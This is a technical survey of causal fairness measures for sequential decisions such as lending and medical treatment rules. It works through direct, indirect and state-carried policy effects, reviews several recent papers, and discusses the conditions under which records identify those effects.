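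The direct effect of zero depends on the mix of states. If 40 percent of group 0 were in good standing, the direct effect would be −0.02, and at 60 percent it would be +0.02. An auditor who repeated the test each year could therefore see the direct effect vanish or change sign even if the dynamics stayed the same.

The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the difference in brackets separately for each state and action, before averaging. In this example, the auditor would see +0.1 and −0.1. Plečko and Bareinboim support this approach with a general ranking of effect measures, from population averages through narrower subgroups to single individuals. A finer measure can detect any causal route that a coarser one can, and sometimes one that the coarser measure misses.

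Finer comparisons need more data and produce more false alarms. 20 states and two actions give 40 comparisons, so an auditor who tests each at the 5 percent level should expect two false alarms even if the dynamics are fair. Averages can also miss an effect within a single state. If a loan moves scores in group 0 up or down by 10 points with equal probability, and scores in group 1 up or down by 50, the average next score is the same for both groups. To find this kind of unfairness, an auditor has to compare the full distributions of the next state.

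### What the experiments tested

Deng and colleagues report three sets of experiments, all on artificial data. The first uses a reward that is 1 or 0, with log-odds $w_0 + w_1Z + w_2S + w_3A$. State and action are both close to 0 in group 0 and close to 1 in group 1. If $L(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, the effects are approximately

$$\mathrm{NDE} \approx L(w_0 + w_1) - L(w_0), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} \approx L(w_0 + w_1 + w_2 + w_3) - L(w_0 + w_1).$$

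They set the other three weights to 0.1 and then to 3, and each time varied $w_0$ from −2.5 to 2.5. The two effects always added up to the total, as the definitions guarantee, so the experiment illustrates the split but doesn't test it. The indirect effect was larger when the weights were 0.1, and the direct effect was larger when they were 3. They take the second result as a sign that the inequality comes mainly from the dynamics.

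That interpretation depends on the order of the split. With $w_0 = 0$ and weights of 3, the paper's formulas give a direct effect of 0.453 and an indirect effect of 0.047. If we hold state and action at group 1's values instead, the direct effect is 0.002 and the indirect effect is 0.498. Changing either the group alone or the state and action together raises the probability of a reward from 0.5 to above 0.95, so whichever we change first accounts for nearly all of the gap.

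The second set tests the identification formulas in Allocation, a simulator in which an agent divides resources between two sites to deal with incidents such as rat infestations. Each site represents a group, and its state is its incident rate. The rate falls by a fixed amount if the agent deals with more than half of the incidents, and otherwise rises. In 64 tests, Deng and colleagues varied how strongly the reward function favoured each group, combining eight values for one group with eight for the other. In another 64, they varied the transitions. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the settings favoured neither group, and grew with the relative advantage. Deng and colleagues repeated the tests in a lending simulator and again detected the unfair settings.

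This is good evidence that the formulas work when all the relevant variables are recorded and one group has a consistent advantage. None of the settings included advantages that cancel across states, a case in which a test based on averages would fail.

The third set evaluates InsightFair, a planning algorithm that uses the formulas. It builds on PETS, a 2018 method that trains several models of the environment, simulates many sequences of actions in them, and takes the first action of the best sequence. InsightFair adds a penalty on the estimated gap in return and checks the direct effects after each round of training. If the dynamics look fair and the groups' states are nearly equal, it considers only plans that treat the groups alike. Otherwise it plans for each group separately. Deng and colleagues compared it with plain PETS and two variants, Fair-A and Fair-S. Fair-A always gives both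 groups the same actions, and Fair-S limits the difference between their states.

Deng and colleagues averaged the learning curves over five runs with different random seeds. In Allocation with unfair dynamics, InsightFair earned slightly less than PETS and Fair-A but had a considerably smaller gap. Fair-S also reduced the gap, but it lowered performance more because it made the advantaged group worse off. With fair dynamics and slightly different starting states, InsightFair made identical decisions for the two groups in most steps, while PETS treated them differently throughout.

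These results provide little evidence about the value of the causal check. When the dynamics are unfair, InsightFair plans for each group separately, just as PETS does, so its smaller gap must come from the penalty. The comparisons don't include a version of PETS with the penalty but without the check, which would have separated their effects. When the dynamics are fair, the check does make a difference, but the algorithm makes identical decisions by design once it classifies the dynamics as fair and the states as close enough. A cancelled direct effect would cause it to wrongly treat the groups alike in an unfair environment.

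In the lending simulator with unfair dynamics, Deng and colleagues found that InsightFair had the smallest "well-being gap", with a return comparable to the other methods, and that Fair-A did worst. The reward in this simulator is the bank's interest minus its losses on defaults, so the gap is a difference in what the bank earns from each group, which may have little to do with how the borrowers fare.

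The printed pseudocode for InsightFair has two problems. It reverses the flag for fair dynamics, so a literal implementation would treat the groups alike only when the dynamics were unfair. Deng's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Building Reliable Autonomous Agents*, repeats this error. The pseudocode also has a tolerance for small differences between the groups' states but none for small direct effects, although an estimate from finite data will almost never be exactly zero.

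None of the experiments uses real records or tests what happens when a hidden variable influences both decisions and outcomes. Deng and colleagues leave partly observed and changing environments to future work. In the thesis, Deng acknowledges that causal models often need "substantial prior knowledge or strong assumptions" about how the data arose, which may not hold in complex real situations.

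### Other approaches and later work

An auditor can also follow the influence of group membership across several steps without splitting the gap at each one. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had already defined long-term fairness this way, as an effect carried along chosen paths through a diagram that covers all the time steps. The paths are chosen to separate discriminatory influences from explainable ones. In principle this could distinguish a disadvantage present at the start from one that the dynamics added at the first step. The per-step split merges the two into a single indirect effect. The auditor has to decide which paths count, and the number of paths grows quickly with the number of steps.

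Later work on similar diagrams has mostly studied decisions rather than outcomes. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) lets transitions and rewards depend on group, as Deng and colleagues do. It assumes that, given the recorded history, no unrecorded variable influences both an action and the next state and reward. The lender that secretly looked at savings would violate this assumption.

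A policy is counterfactually fair if belonging to another group would not have changed any person's chance of each decision, with their past decisions and noise terms held fixed. The lender fails this test even though it ignores group membership. With equal starts, members of group 0 would on average have been 8.6 percentage points more likely to get a loan at the second decision had they belonged to group 1, because more of them would have been in good standing.

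Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, estimate what a person's state would have been in another group by matching ranks. If someone's pain score is at the 70th percentile for their group and history, the method assigns them the 70th percentile score for the other group, given the corresponding history there. A policy that learns from the states a person would have had in every group, with rewards averaged over the groups, can then be counterfactually fair. The 2025 method required additive noise in the state and reward, while this one requires only that each increase strictly with its own noise term. Even this weaker condition fails for a state with two values, such as good or bad standing, if its probabilities differ by group.

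Unlike Deng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to real data, from a study of opioid misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning algorithm chose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. An algorithm that relied on reported pain could underestimate their need and give them fewer of the expensive calls. Group membership would then affect the recorded state through how patients describe their pain, and an auditor who assumed the record was accurate would compare patients whose actual pain differed.

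Missing outcomes cause a different problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) observes that the methods it reviews, including Deng and colleagues', all assume fully available outcomes. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If the reward were repayment, the identification formula would need average rewards for refused applicants, which the records would not contain. The lending example avoids this because its reward is next year's standing, which is recorded for everyone.

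Comparing only approved applicants does not help, because groups that look equal among the approved can still differ among the refused. Valdrighi and colleagues consider filling in the refused applicants' missing outcomes with a prediction model, and show that this shifts the measured gap in repayment ability by $r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0$, where $r_z$ is the share of group $z$ that the lender refuses and $\epsilon_z$ is how much the model overestimates repayment among them. If the lender refuses 56 percent of group 0 and the model overestimates their repayment by 5 points, but is accurate for group 1, a gap in group 1's favour will look 2.8 points smaller than it is.

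## The policy as the cause: comparing its effect through the state across groups

To measure the lender's contribution to the gap, an auditor compares the audited policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$ within each group. Part of the policy's effect on a given step comes from the decision at that step, and the rest comes from the states that earlier decisions produced. The auditor calculates both parts for each group and compares the groups.

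In this comparison, the auditor uses group membership only to sort people, and so does not have to say what it would mean to change somebody's race. Yu and Elwert (2023) take a similar approach in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*. They explain observed gaps through a treatment that the groups receive differently, which avoids what they call "possibly ill-defined causal effects of group membership".

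### Switching policy at the last step

To explain the reward at step $t$, we need three runs of the process in each group. One follows $\pi$ throughout, and another follows $\pi_0$ throughout. The third is a hybrid, written $h$, that follows $\pi$ up to step $t-1$ and then switches to $\pi_0$ for the decision at step $t$. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, use the hybrid run to separate a policy's immediate effect from its delayed effect, then split each effect by whether it passes through a further mediator.

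Let $p_t^{\pi}(s \mid z)$ be the share of group $z$ in state $s$ at step $t$ under $\pi$, and let $r_z(s,a)$ be that group's average reward in state $s$ after action $a$. The average rewards in the three runs are

$$E[R_t(\pi) \mid Z=z] = \sum_s p_t^{\pi}(s \mid z) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r_z(s,a),$$
$$E[R_t(h) \mid Z=z] = \sum_s p_t^{\pi}(s \mid z) \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, r_z(s,a),$$
$$E[R_t(\pi_0) \mid Z=z] = \sum_s p_t^{\pi_0}(s \mid z) \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, r_z(s,a).$$

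The runs under $\pi$ and $h$ arrive at step $t$ with the same mix of states, so any difference between their rewards comes from the latest decision. The runs under $h$ and $\pi_0$ use the same rule at step $t$ but arrive with different mixes of states. The difference between their rewards is the state-carried policy effect:

$$\text{latest decision} = E[R_t(\pi) \mid Z=z] - E[R_t(h) \mid Z=z],$$
$$\text{state-carried} = E[R_t(h) \mid Z=z] - E[R_t(\pi_0) \mid Z=z].$$

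Within each group, the latest-decision effect and the state-carried effect add up to the policy's total effect on the reward. The reward gap between groups under $\pi$ is therefore the gap under $\pi_0$ plus the differences between the groups in each of these two effects. At the first step the state-carried effect is zero, because both policies start with the same applicants.

### The lender compared with no lending

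If the reference policy is never to lend, the three runs give the following results after two decisions.

| Share in good standing after two decisions | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lend | 0.344 | 0.516 | 0.172 |
| Lender's rule, then refuse everyone | 0.362 | 0.561 | 0.199 |
| Lender's rule both times | 0.406 | 0.679 | 0.273 |

Of the 0.273 gap, 0.172 would exist without any lending. The latest decision adds 0.044 to good standing in group 0 and 0.118 in group 1, which widens the gap by 0.074. The policy's effect through the state adds another 0.018 in group 0 and 0.045 in group 1, which widens the gap by another 0.027.

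The lender ignores group membership and helps both groups, but its first-round loans helped group 1 more. They raised the share in good standing by $0.44 \times 0.1 = 0.044$ in group 0 and by $0.56 \times 0.2 = 0.112$ in group 1. Four tenths of each increase lasts to the next step, so the state-carried difference is $0.4 \times (0.112 - 0.044) = 0.027$. Most of this difference arises because a loan has a larger effect in group 1. If the effect were 0.1 in both groups, the unequal approval rates alone would produce a state-carried difference of 0.005.

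At the same step, the indirect effect of group membership was 0.129. An auditor could describe both 0.129 and 0.027 as effects "through the state", but only 0.027 measures what the lender's earlier decisions added to the gap. The larger figure also includes the effects of the groups' unequal starts and job markets.

The part carried through the state grows as lending continues and settles at 0.054 in the long run, twice its value at the second decision. The part from the latest decision rises only from 0.074 to 0.081.

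As with group membership, the split depends on whether the state or the latest decision changes first. The hybrid run changes the state while the latest decision stays at $\pi_0$, which is the order Pearl used for the indirect effect. The definitions of the NDE and NIE adopted earlier require the opposite run, in which the lender refuses everyone in the first round and applies its usual rule in the second. The latest decision would then account for 0.063 and the state for 0.038. The two orders differ by 0.011 because earlier loans put more people in good standing, and the lender approves them more often. In the hybrid run, the benefit of these extra approvals counts toward the latest decision.

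### Why one experiment is enough

To observe the nested counterfactual in the smoking example, researchers would have had to make the same person both smoke and not smoke. The hybrid run has no such requirement, so a lender could carry it out in an experiment. The lender would randomly assign applicants in each group to one of the three runs. For those in the hybrid run, it would apply its usual rule in the first year and refuse everyone in the second. Detecting small effects would take many applicants. For example, for the estimate of 0.027 to be twice its standard error, the hybrid and never-lend runs would each need about 5,000 applicants from each group.

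The experiment is possible because a policy consists of separate decisions, which the lender can set independently. The early ones determine the state, and the last one acts on the reward. In the smoking example, a single exposure affects both blood pressure and the heart. For such cases, some researchers imagine the treatment split into components so that they can define direct and indirect effects "within a single world" (*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, 2026). A policy spread over time is already split this way, so the auditor does not need to assume cross-world independence.

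This reasoning requires that earlier decisions affect the reward at step $t$ only through $S_t$. Suppose people refused in the first year take out expensive payday loans that the records omit, and the repayments damage their standing in the second year. The experiment would still correctly measure the effect of the first-year decisions, but part of that effect would not pass through recorded standing. To isolate the part that does, the auditor would have to combine a person's standing under $\pi$ with their hidden debt under $\pi_0$. No single run produces that combination, so the auditor would face the cross-world problem again.

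### Choosing the reference policy

The figures 0.172, 0.074 and 0.027 all depend on comparing the lender with no lending. Other reference policies give different values, and even different signs.

| Reference policy | Gap under the reference | Added by latest decision | Added through the state | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lend | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.273 |
| Approve half of all applicants at random | 0.242 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.273 |
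| Approve everyone | 0.312 | −0.026 | −0.013 | 0.273 |

The lender's effect on the gap depends on the policy it is compared with. It widens the gap by 0.101 compared with not lending and narrows it by 0.039 compared with approving everyone. The random lottery gives out nearly as many loans as the lender does, so comparing the two shows the effect of choosing applicants by their standing. Compared with the lottery, the lender leaves group 0 slightly worse off and group 1 better off.

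An auditor should therefore choose the reference policy to match the decision at issue. A regulator considering whether a bank may replace its old rule should compare the new rule with the old one. Never lending is a reasonable reference for measuring everything a lender has contributed since the records began, though the starting gap includes the effects of any earlier loans. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) also uses a do-nothing reference, comparing policies for sending people activity suggestions with one that never sends any, on the same simulated participants.

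A policy of never lending is a poor reference when the outcome is repayment, because nobody would have a loan to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues note that if an auditor fills in missing repayments with predictions, the policy also affects the measured gap by determining whose outcomes are predicted. Under a policy of never lending, every outcome would be a prediction.

Yu and Elwert analyse a single treatment rather than a sequence, but they show which parts of a gap depend on the reference. They divide a gap into four:

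- The baseline is the gap that would exist if nobody received the treatment.
- Prevalence is the part due to the groups receiving the treatment at different rates.
- Effect is the part due to the treatment having a different average effect in each group.
- Selection is the part due to one group's treatment going more often to the members who gain most from it.

For the lender's first decision, the 0.248 gap splits into 0.180 for baseline, 0.012 for prevalence, 0.056 for effect and 0 for selection. If we count refusal as the treatment, the baseline part is the gap when everyone is approved, which is 0.280. The effect part becomes −0.044, and prevalence and selection do not change. Yu and Elwert therefore call the choice of label "a substantive decision" for interpreting the baseline and effect parts.

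Selection can create a gap even if both groups get the same number of loans and the same average benefit from a loan. Suppose a loan adds 0.2 to the chance of good standing for half of each group and nothing for the other half. If a lender gives loans to a random half of group 0, the share of that group in good standing rises by 0.05. If it gives loans to exactly the half of group 1 that benefits, that group's share rises by 0.10.

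### Lear and Zhang's qualification gain

Lear and Zhang (ICLR 2025) compare whole trajectories under a policy with those under a lender that never approves anyone. They measure how much people's qualifications improve, rather than how qualified people are. A qualification gain function $g_z(s,s')$ gives the value of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ for a member of group $z$. Gains must add up along a trajectory, so a borrower's total gain depends only on their first and last states. Let $V_z^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected total gain under policy $\pi$ for a member of group $z$ who starts in state $s$, and let $\bar V_z^{\pi}$ be its average over the group's starting states. The policy meets "qualification gain parity" if $\bar V_1^{\pi} = \bar V_0^{\pi}$.

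To divide the difference, Lear and Zhang define a virtual policy, which we can write as $v$. States change as they would under $\pi$, but at each step the borrower receives credit only for the gain that a refusal would have produced on average:

$$V_z^{v}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, 0, z)\, g_z(s,s') + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,z)\, V_z^{v}(s').$$

Nobody could carry out this policy in a single run, because it credits a borrower with one transition and continues from another. But the expected gain at each step is the gain in the hybrid run that switches to refusal at that step. Doing a separate hybrid run for each step would therefore give all the terms, which sum to $\bar V_z^{v}$.

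Lear and Zhang then define a direct, an indirect and a spurious policy effect. With group 1 as the advantaged group, the correct formulas are

$$\mathrm{DPE} = (\bar V_1^{\pi} - \bar V_1^{v}) - (\bar V_0^{\pi} - \bar V_0^{v}),$$
$$\mathrm{IPE} = (\bar V_1^{v} - \bar V_1^{\pi_0}) - (\bar V_0^{v} - \bar V_0^{\pi_0}),$$
$$\mathrm{SPE} = \bar V_1^{\pi_0} - \bar V_0^{\pi_0}.$$

The first two formulas, as published, contain a misprint, with $\bar V_1^{v}$ where $\bar V_0^{v}$ belongs. As printed, they make the direct effect equal the whole gap and the indirect effect equal minus the spurious effect. The three effects still add up to the right total, so checking the sum does not reveal the mistake.

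Lear and Zhang use "spurious effect" to mean the whole difference in gains that would exist without lending, including any direct effect of group membership on the dynamics, such as group 1's better job market. Zhang and Bareinboim use "spurious" in a different sense.

If we define the gain as the change in standing, the lender's two decisions give these results.

| Average gain over two decisions | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
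|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.088 | 0.230 | 0.142 |
| Indirect | −0.026 | −0.067 | −0.041 |
| Without lending | −0.056 | −0.084 | −0.028 |
| Total | 0.006 | 0.079 | 0.073 |

The first loans raised everyone's later prospects, but the indirect effect is negative in both groups because Lear and Zhang measure the change in standing rather than its level. First-round lending raised group 1's standing by 0.112, of which 0.045 remained a step later. The 0.112 increase counts as a direct gain in the first round, and the loss of the other 0.067 counts as an indirect effect in the second. The state-carried effect on standing itself is positive in both groups, so the negative sign does not mean that earlier loans harmed borrowers.

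The total of 0.073 also leaves out the 20-point gap at the start. Lear and Zhang include it by adding an imaginary earlier period in which both groups have the same distribution of qualifications. Each group's move from that shared distribution to its actual starting point counts as a gain or loss. For the lender, this adds 0.2, for a full gap of 0.273. The method assumes that no variable influences both group membership and starting qualifications.

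Their Proposition 1 relates the direct part to the benefit of a loan, which is the extra gain a person in state $s$ can expect from approval:

$$\Delta_z(s) = \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,1,z) - P(s' \mid s,0,z)\big)\, g_z(s,s').$$

If $\eta_z^{\pi}(s \to s')$ is the expected number of times that someone who starts in $s$ will be in state $s'$, the direct part is

$$V_z^{\pi}(s) - V_z^{v}(s) = \sum_{s'} \eta_z^{\pi}(s \to s')\, \pi(1 \mid s')\, \Delta_z(s').$$

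The printed proposition has $s$ instead of $s'$ in the last two factors, but the proof in the appendix has the correct version. We derive the proposition by subtracting the equation for $V_z^{v}$ from the one for $V_z^{\pi}$. Both sets of states evolve in the same way, so at each step only the credited gains differ, and only when the lender approves, by $\Delta_z$ on average. For our lender, the direct part is the number of loans per person multiplied by the value of a loan, which is $0.882 \times 0.1 = 0.088$ in group 0 and $1.151 \times 0.2 = 0.230$ in group 1.

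The indirect part depends on how lending changes the number of visits to each state:

$$V_z^{v}(s) - V_z^{\pi_0}(s) = \sum_{s'} \big(\eta_z^{\pi}(s \to s') - \eta_z^{\pi_0}(s \to s')\big) \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s',0,z)\, g_z(s',s'').$$

### Equal treatment for equal benefit

Lear and Zhang use this result to connect the direct effect with benefit fairness, a criterion that Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) proposed in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*. A policy satisfies it if people who would benefit equally have the same chance of treatment whatever their group:

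$$P(A=1 \mid \Delta=\delta, Z=0) = P(A=1 \mid \Delta=\delta, Z=1) \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

Plečko and Bareinboim give the invented example of a hospital where cancer surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by a third of their severity score, which ranges from 0 to 1. This benefit is the same for men and women with the same score. Surgeons can operate on only half of all patients, so they choose those with scores above 0.5. The rule satisfies benefit fairness, but men are more severely ill on average, so 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women have surgery. The entire difference is an indirect effect of sex through severity.

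The surgeons might prefer to compare only patients whose lives surgery would save. Among those patients, the rule treats seven eighths of the men but half of the women. This comparison is the basis of another criterion, principal fairness. However, nobody can identify these patients, and even unlimited experimental data would not determine the two fractions without a further assumption, such as that surgery never kills anyone who would have survived without it.

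Benefits can reflect unfairness. In a continuation of the example, women are less ill because regular screening detects their cancers earlier, and the surgeons decide that this should not reduce women's access to surgery. They estimate how ill each woman would have been without this advantage and apply one cutoff to the adjusted benefits. Men and women then receive surgery at equal rates, but the average gain in two-year survival falls from 12.5 to 11.6 percentage points in the example's model. Alternatively, the surgeons could use actual benefits and set different cutoffs for men and women to limit the difference in treatment rates. With a limit of 20 percentage points, they would treat about 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women.

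Benefit fairness gives surprising results on the lending examples. In the first town, a loan is worth 0.1 to everyone in group 0 and 0.2 to everyone in group 1. No two people from different groups benefit equally, so there is no one to compare and the lender passes. A lender that refused everyone in group 0 would also pass. In the second town, where group has no direct effect on how people fare, a loan is worth 0.1 to everyone, so the criterion requires equal approval rates. The lender fails because it approves 44 percent of one group and 56 percent of the other. *FairITR* (2026) uses a simpler criterion, which requires each group to have the same probability of each treatment regardless of benefit. Both lenders violate it by 0.12.

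Lear and Zhang show that benefit fairness makes the direct policy effect zero if benefits have the same distribution among the people each group's trajectories produce. If the distributions differ, equal treatment for equal benefit can leave a large direct effect. The surgery rule, for example, raises men's average survival by 19 percentage points and women's by 6. A policy that treats nobody satisfies benefit fairness and has zero direct effect, so Lear and Zhang go too far in calling the two aims "incompatible" in such cases. They also suggest adjusting the gain function so that benefits do not depend on group. For our lender, this would mean counting a gain in group 1 as half as valuable as the same gain in group 0, which would remove much of the measured disparity without changing anybody's credit standing.

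### Lear and Zhang's lending simulations

Lear and Zhang tested their approach in a simulated lending market, where a neural network decides whether to approve each applicant. An approved applicant's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after default. Scores can also drift up or down by one point for reasons unrelated to lending. Lear and Zhang make the gain function proportional to the change in the cube of the score, reasoning that progress is harder at higher levels. A rise from 6 to 7 therefore counts about 18 times as much as a rise from 1 to 2, so the choice of function strongly affects which group appears to gain more.

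The first of three settings used repayment probabilities estimated from data on Home Credit borrowers, and the second used probabilities estimated from data on Lending Club borrowers. In both, the disadvantaged group started with lower scores. In the third, both groups started with the same scores, but the disadvantaged group's scores were more likely to drift down and less likely to drift up.

Lear and Zhang trained two versions of their method. PPO-C maximises the bank's profit with a penalty on the squared difference in qualification gain. PPO-Cb adds a penalty for giving people in different groups different chances of a loan, which is largest when their benefits are similar. They compared these with three baselines:

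- PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and here it pursued only profit.
- A-PPO also penalises unequal approval rates among applicants who would repay.
- F-PPO-L also penalises differences between the groups' distributions of features.

Both new methods produced smaller differences in qualification gain than the baselines, as expected, since only they penalised those differences in training. PPO-C earned profits fairly close to the baselines', while PPO-Cb tended to earn less. PPO-Cb had a smaller difference in gain than PPO-C in the first setting and a similar one in the other two. In the first two settings, Lear and Zhang also tested the version that includes the starting gap. Both methods brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the baselines did.

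During training, the direct policy effect changed more than the indirect effect, and PPO-Cb reduced the direct effect more noticeably. The direct effect was also smaller when the penalty for violating benefit fairness was heavier. Lear and Zhang conclude that training is better at reducing a policy's immediate impact than its delayed impact. The size of the difference is uncertain because they show these results in graphs without printed values and don't state how many training runs they averaged. Training adjusts approval probabilities, which affect the direct effect immediately, whereas the indirect effect changes only as loans move people between states. The pattern may therefore reflect how slowly scores moved in this simulator, and might not appear in a market where one loan could greatly change a borrower's prospects.

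Training cannot change the spurious effect, because it is defined under a policy that never lends. If the spurious effect is not zero, a lender can equalize total gains only if lending benefits one group more than the other. In the third setting, for instance, a lender that equalized total gains would be making up for the disadvantaged group's worse drift. An auditor who wanted lending to benefit both groups equally would have to look at the sum of the direct and indirect effects rather than the total effect.

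### Treatment rules in medicine

Medical statisticians ask a related question about individualized treatment rules, which assign treatments based on patients' characteristics. In *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Rockwell, Smith and colleagues (2026) divide the gain of a rule over a reference rule into a part that passes through a chosen mediator and a part that does not. These are the natural indirect and direct effects, respectively, with $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ replacing the values 1 and 0 of the cause. One of the paper's formulas for estimating the indirect part uses the opposite order, so the two parts would not sum to the total gain, but the accompanying algorithm is correct.

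The lender's hybrid run separates the effects of decisions made at different times, whereas Rockwell and colleagues separate two routes by which a single decision takes effect. Their method therefore needs a cross-world assumption, even in a randomised trial. The direct and indirect effects also depend on both rules, because only patients whom the rules treat differently can contribute to them. If a rule never treats anyone whose mediator would respond, the indirect effect is zero, even if the treatment works through that mediator in other patients.

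They applied the method to TRIUMPH, a trial that randomly assigned 140 patients with resistant hypertension to an intensive four-month lifestyle programme or to standard education and advice. Their rule assigned the programme to patients with above-average risk, based on inflammation, fitness and blood pressure, and the reference rule assigned everyone to standard education and advice. The outcome was a score for executive function, the mental abilities used in planning and self-control.

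| Mediator | Total gain | Direct | Indirect | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygenation of the brain | 3.66 | 3.43 | 0.23 | 3.5% |
| Aerobic fitness | 3.76 | 3.48 | 0.28 | 7.0% |
| Sleep quality | 4.52 | 4.41 | 0.11 | 2.3% |

Rockwell and colleagues analysed each mediator separately, so each "direct" effect includes any effect through the other two mediators. None of the indirect effects was clearly different from zero, but with only 113 to 120 patients in each analysis, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In simulations with 400 patients, the 95 percent interval for the indirect effect was 0.42 to 0.47 wide, while the total effect was only 0.5. They also note that standard advice may itself have helped, in which case the rule's gain over no care at all would be larger.

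Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, estimate direct and indirect effects for patients with given characteristics, so that a doctor can see why a rule recommends a treatment for those patients. They also define rules that maximise only the benefit along chosen routes, and apply their methods to allocating kidneys from donors with hepatitis C. An auditor could use either approach to compare groups by estimating the effects separately in each, but would then have even fewer patients for each estimate.

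## When data can reveal these effects, and how an evolving state gets in the way

We calculated every effect for the lender so far from equations we wrote ourselves. An auditor has only records, and must first show that the records determine the effects. Statisticians call this step identification.

The difficulty lies in the nested counterfactual. We can always write its average as

$$E[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y(1,m) \mid M(0)=m]\, P(M(0)=m),$$

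but nobody observes both $Y(1,m)$ and $M(0)$ for the same person. Pearl's mediation formula replaces $E[Y(1,m) \mid M(0)=m]$ with the average outcome in group 1 among people whose mediator is $m$, and $P(M(0)=m)$ with the share of group 0 that has this value. Four conditions together justify the replacement: consistency, no unmeasured confounding, positivity and cross-world independence. They only have to hold among people with the same recorded covariates $X$, such as age.

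### Consistency

For a person in group $z$, consistency requires that the recorded mediator is $M(z)$, and that if this mediator is $m$, the recorded outcome is $Y(z,m)$. The condition fails when one recorded value covers different versions of the mediator. For example, the records may show only "approved" when some borrowers got a five-year loan at a fixed rate and others got a one-month loan at very high interest. "The outcome with approval" could then mean the outcome under either loan.

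The outcome must also depend only on the mediator's value, not on how it came about, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) point out in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. This condition can fail for credit standing, since a borrower who reached good standing by repaying debts may have better prospects than one who reached it because a clerk mistakenly deleted an old default.

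### No unmeasured confounding

This condition has two parts:

$$\{Y(z,m), M(z)\} \perp Z \mid X \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(z,m) \perp M \mid Z=z, X,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The first part rules out unrecorded variables that are associated with group and also influence the mediator or the outcome. Age was such a variable when one group had more people over 40.

The second part rules out unrecorded variables that influence both the mediator and the outcome. In one example, everyone starts in the same standing, and half of each group has savings that the lender can see but the records omit. Savings raise the chance of good standing from 0.3 to 0.7, and loans have no effect. The lender approves everyone with savings in group 0, but only half of those with savings in group 1. Group membership therefore has no direct or indirect effect on anyone's standing. But in group 1, 70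 percent of approved applicants and 43 percent of refused applicants end up in good standing, so the mediation formula gives $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.433 = 0.567$, when the true value is 0.5. An auditor would wrongly find a direct benefit of 0.067 from belonging to group 1 and an equal loss through approvals.

The formula can give correct answers despite a violation. In the earlier example of the town where the lender secretly approved exactly those with savings, it still gave the correct effects of group, because approval revealed savings equally well in both groups.

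Pearl requires that neither the cause nor the mediator affect the covariates. In a drug trial, anything doctors recorded before the first dose meets this requirement. Few covariates meet it in an audit by race or sex, because group membership begins at birth and may influence schooling, income and neighbourhood. An auditor can adjust for year of birth, but adjusting for education would remove part of the effect under study.

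### Positivity

Positivity requires every group to contain every mediator value at each value of the covariates. For the effects as we have defined them, it is enough that any mediator value that occurs in group 0 also occurs in group 1. *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (Díaz, Williams and Rudolph, 2022) uses a weaker condition of this kind for mediators measured repeatedly.

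In the lending example, 12 percent of group 0 are in bad standing and get a loan. If the lender refused everyone in group 1 who was in bad standing, the records would not show how group 1 borrowers in bad standing fare after getting a loan. Their chance of moving to good standing could be anything from 0 to 1, so the direct effect could be anything from 0.084 to 0.204. The true value is 0.144.

A strict cutoff that applies equally to both groups causes no such problem. If the lender never approves anyone in bad standing, the formula does not require how those borrowers would fare if approved. An auditor would need that information to compare this lender with a more generous one, but the records don't contain it.

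### Cross-world independence

The remaining condition allows us to drop "$M(0)=m$" from $E[Y(1,m) \mid M(0)=m]$:

$$Y(1,m) \perp M(0) \mid X \quad \text{for every } m.$$

This condition means that knowing the mediator people would have had in group 0 does not help predict their outcome in group 1 with the mediator set to $m$. Splitting the effect in the reverse order requires a different condition, $Y(0,m) \perp M(1)$, so an auditor who reports both orders needs both conditions to hold.

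To see how this can fail, suppose again that everyone starts in the same standing, and that half of each group is unusually persuasive, a trait the records omit. Members of group 0 have to argue their case at a branch, and the lender approves the persuasive half. A computer handles applications from group 1 and approves half at random. Everyone has a 0.5 chance of good standing afterwards, except persuasive members of group 1 who get a loan. They can use it to start a business, which raises their chance to 0.9.

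Persuasiveness influences only approval in group 0 and only the outcome in group 1, so it does not confound approval and the outcome within either group. In group 1, 70 percent of approved applicants and 50 percent of refused applicants end up in good standing, so the formula gives $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. But the people whom the lender would have approved in group 0 are exactly those who would benefit from a loan in group 1, so the true value is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. The total effect is 0.1, which the formula splits into a direct effect of 0.1 and an indirect effect of zero. The true direct effect is 0.2 and the true indirect effect is −0.1.

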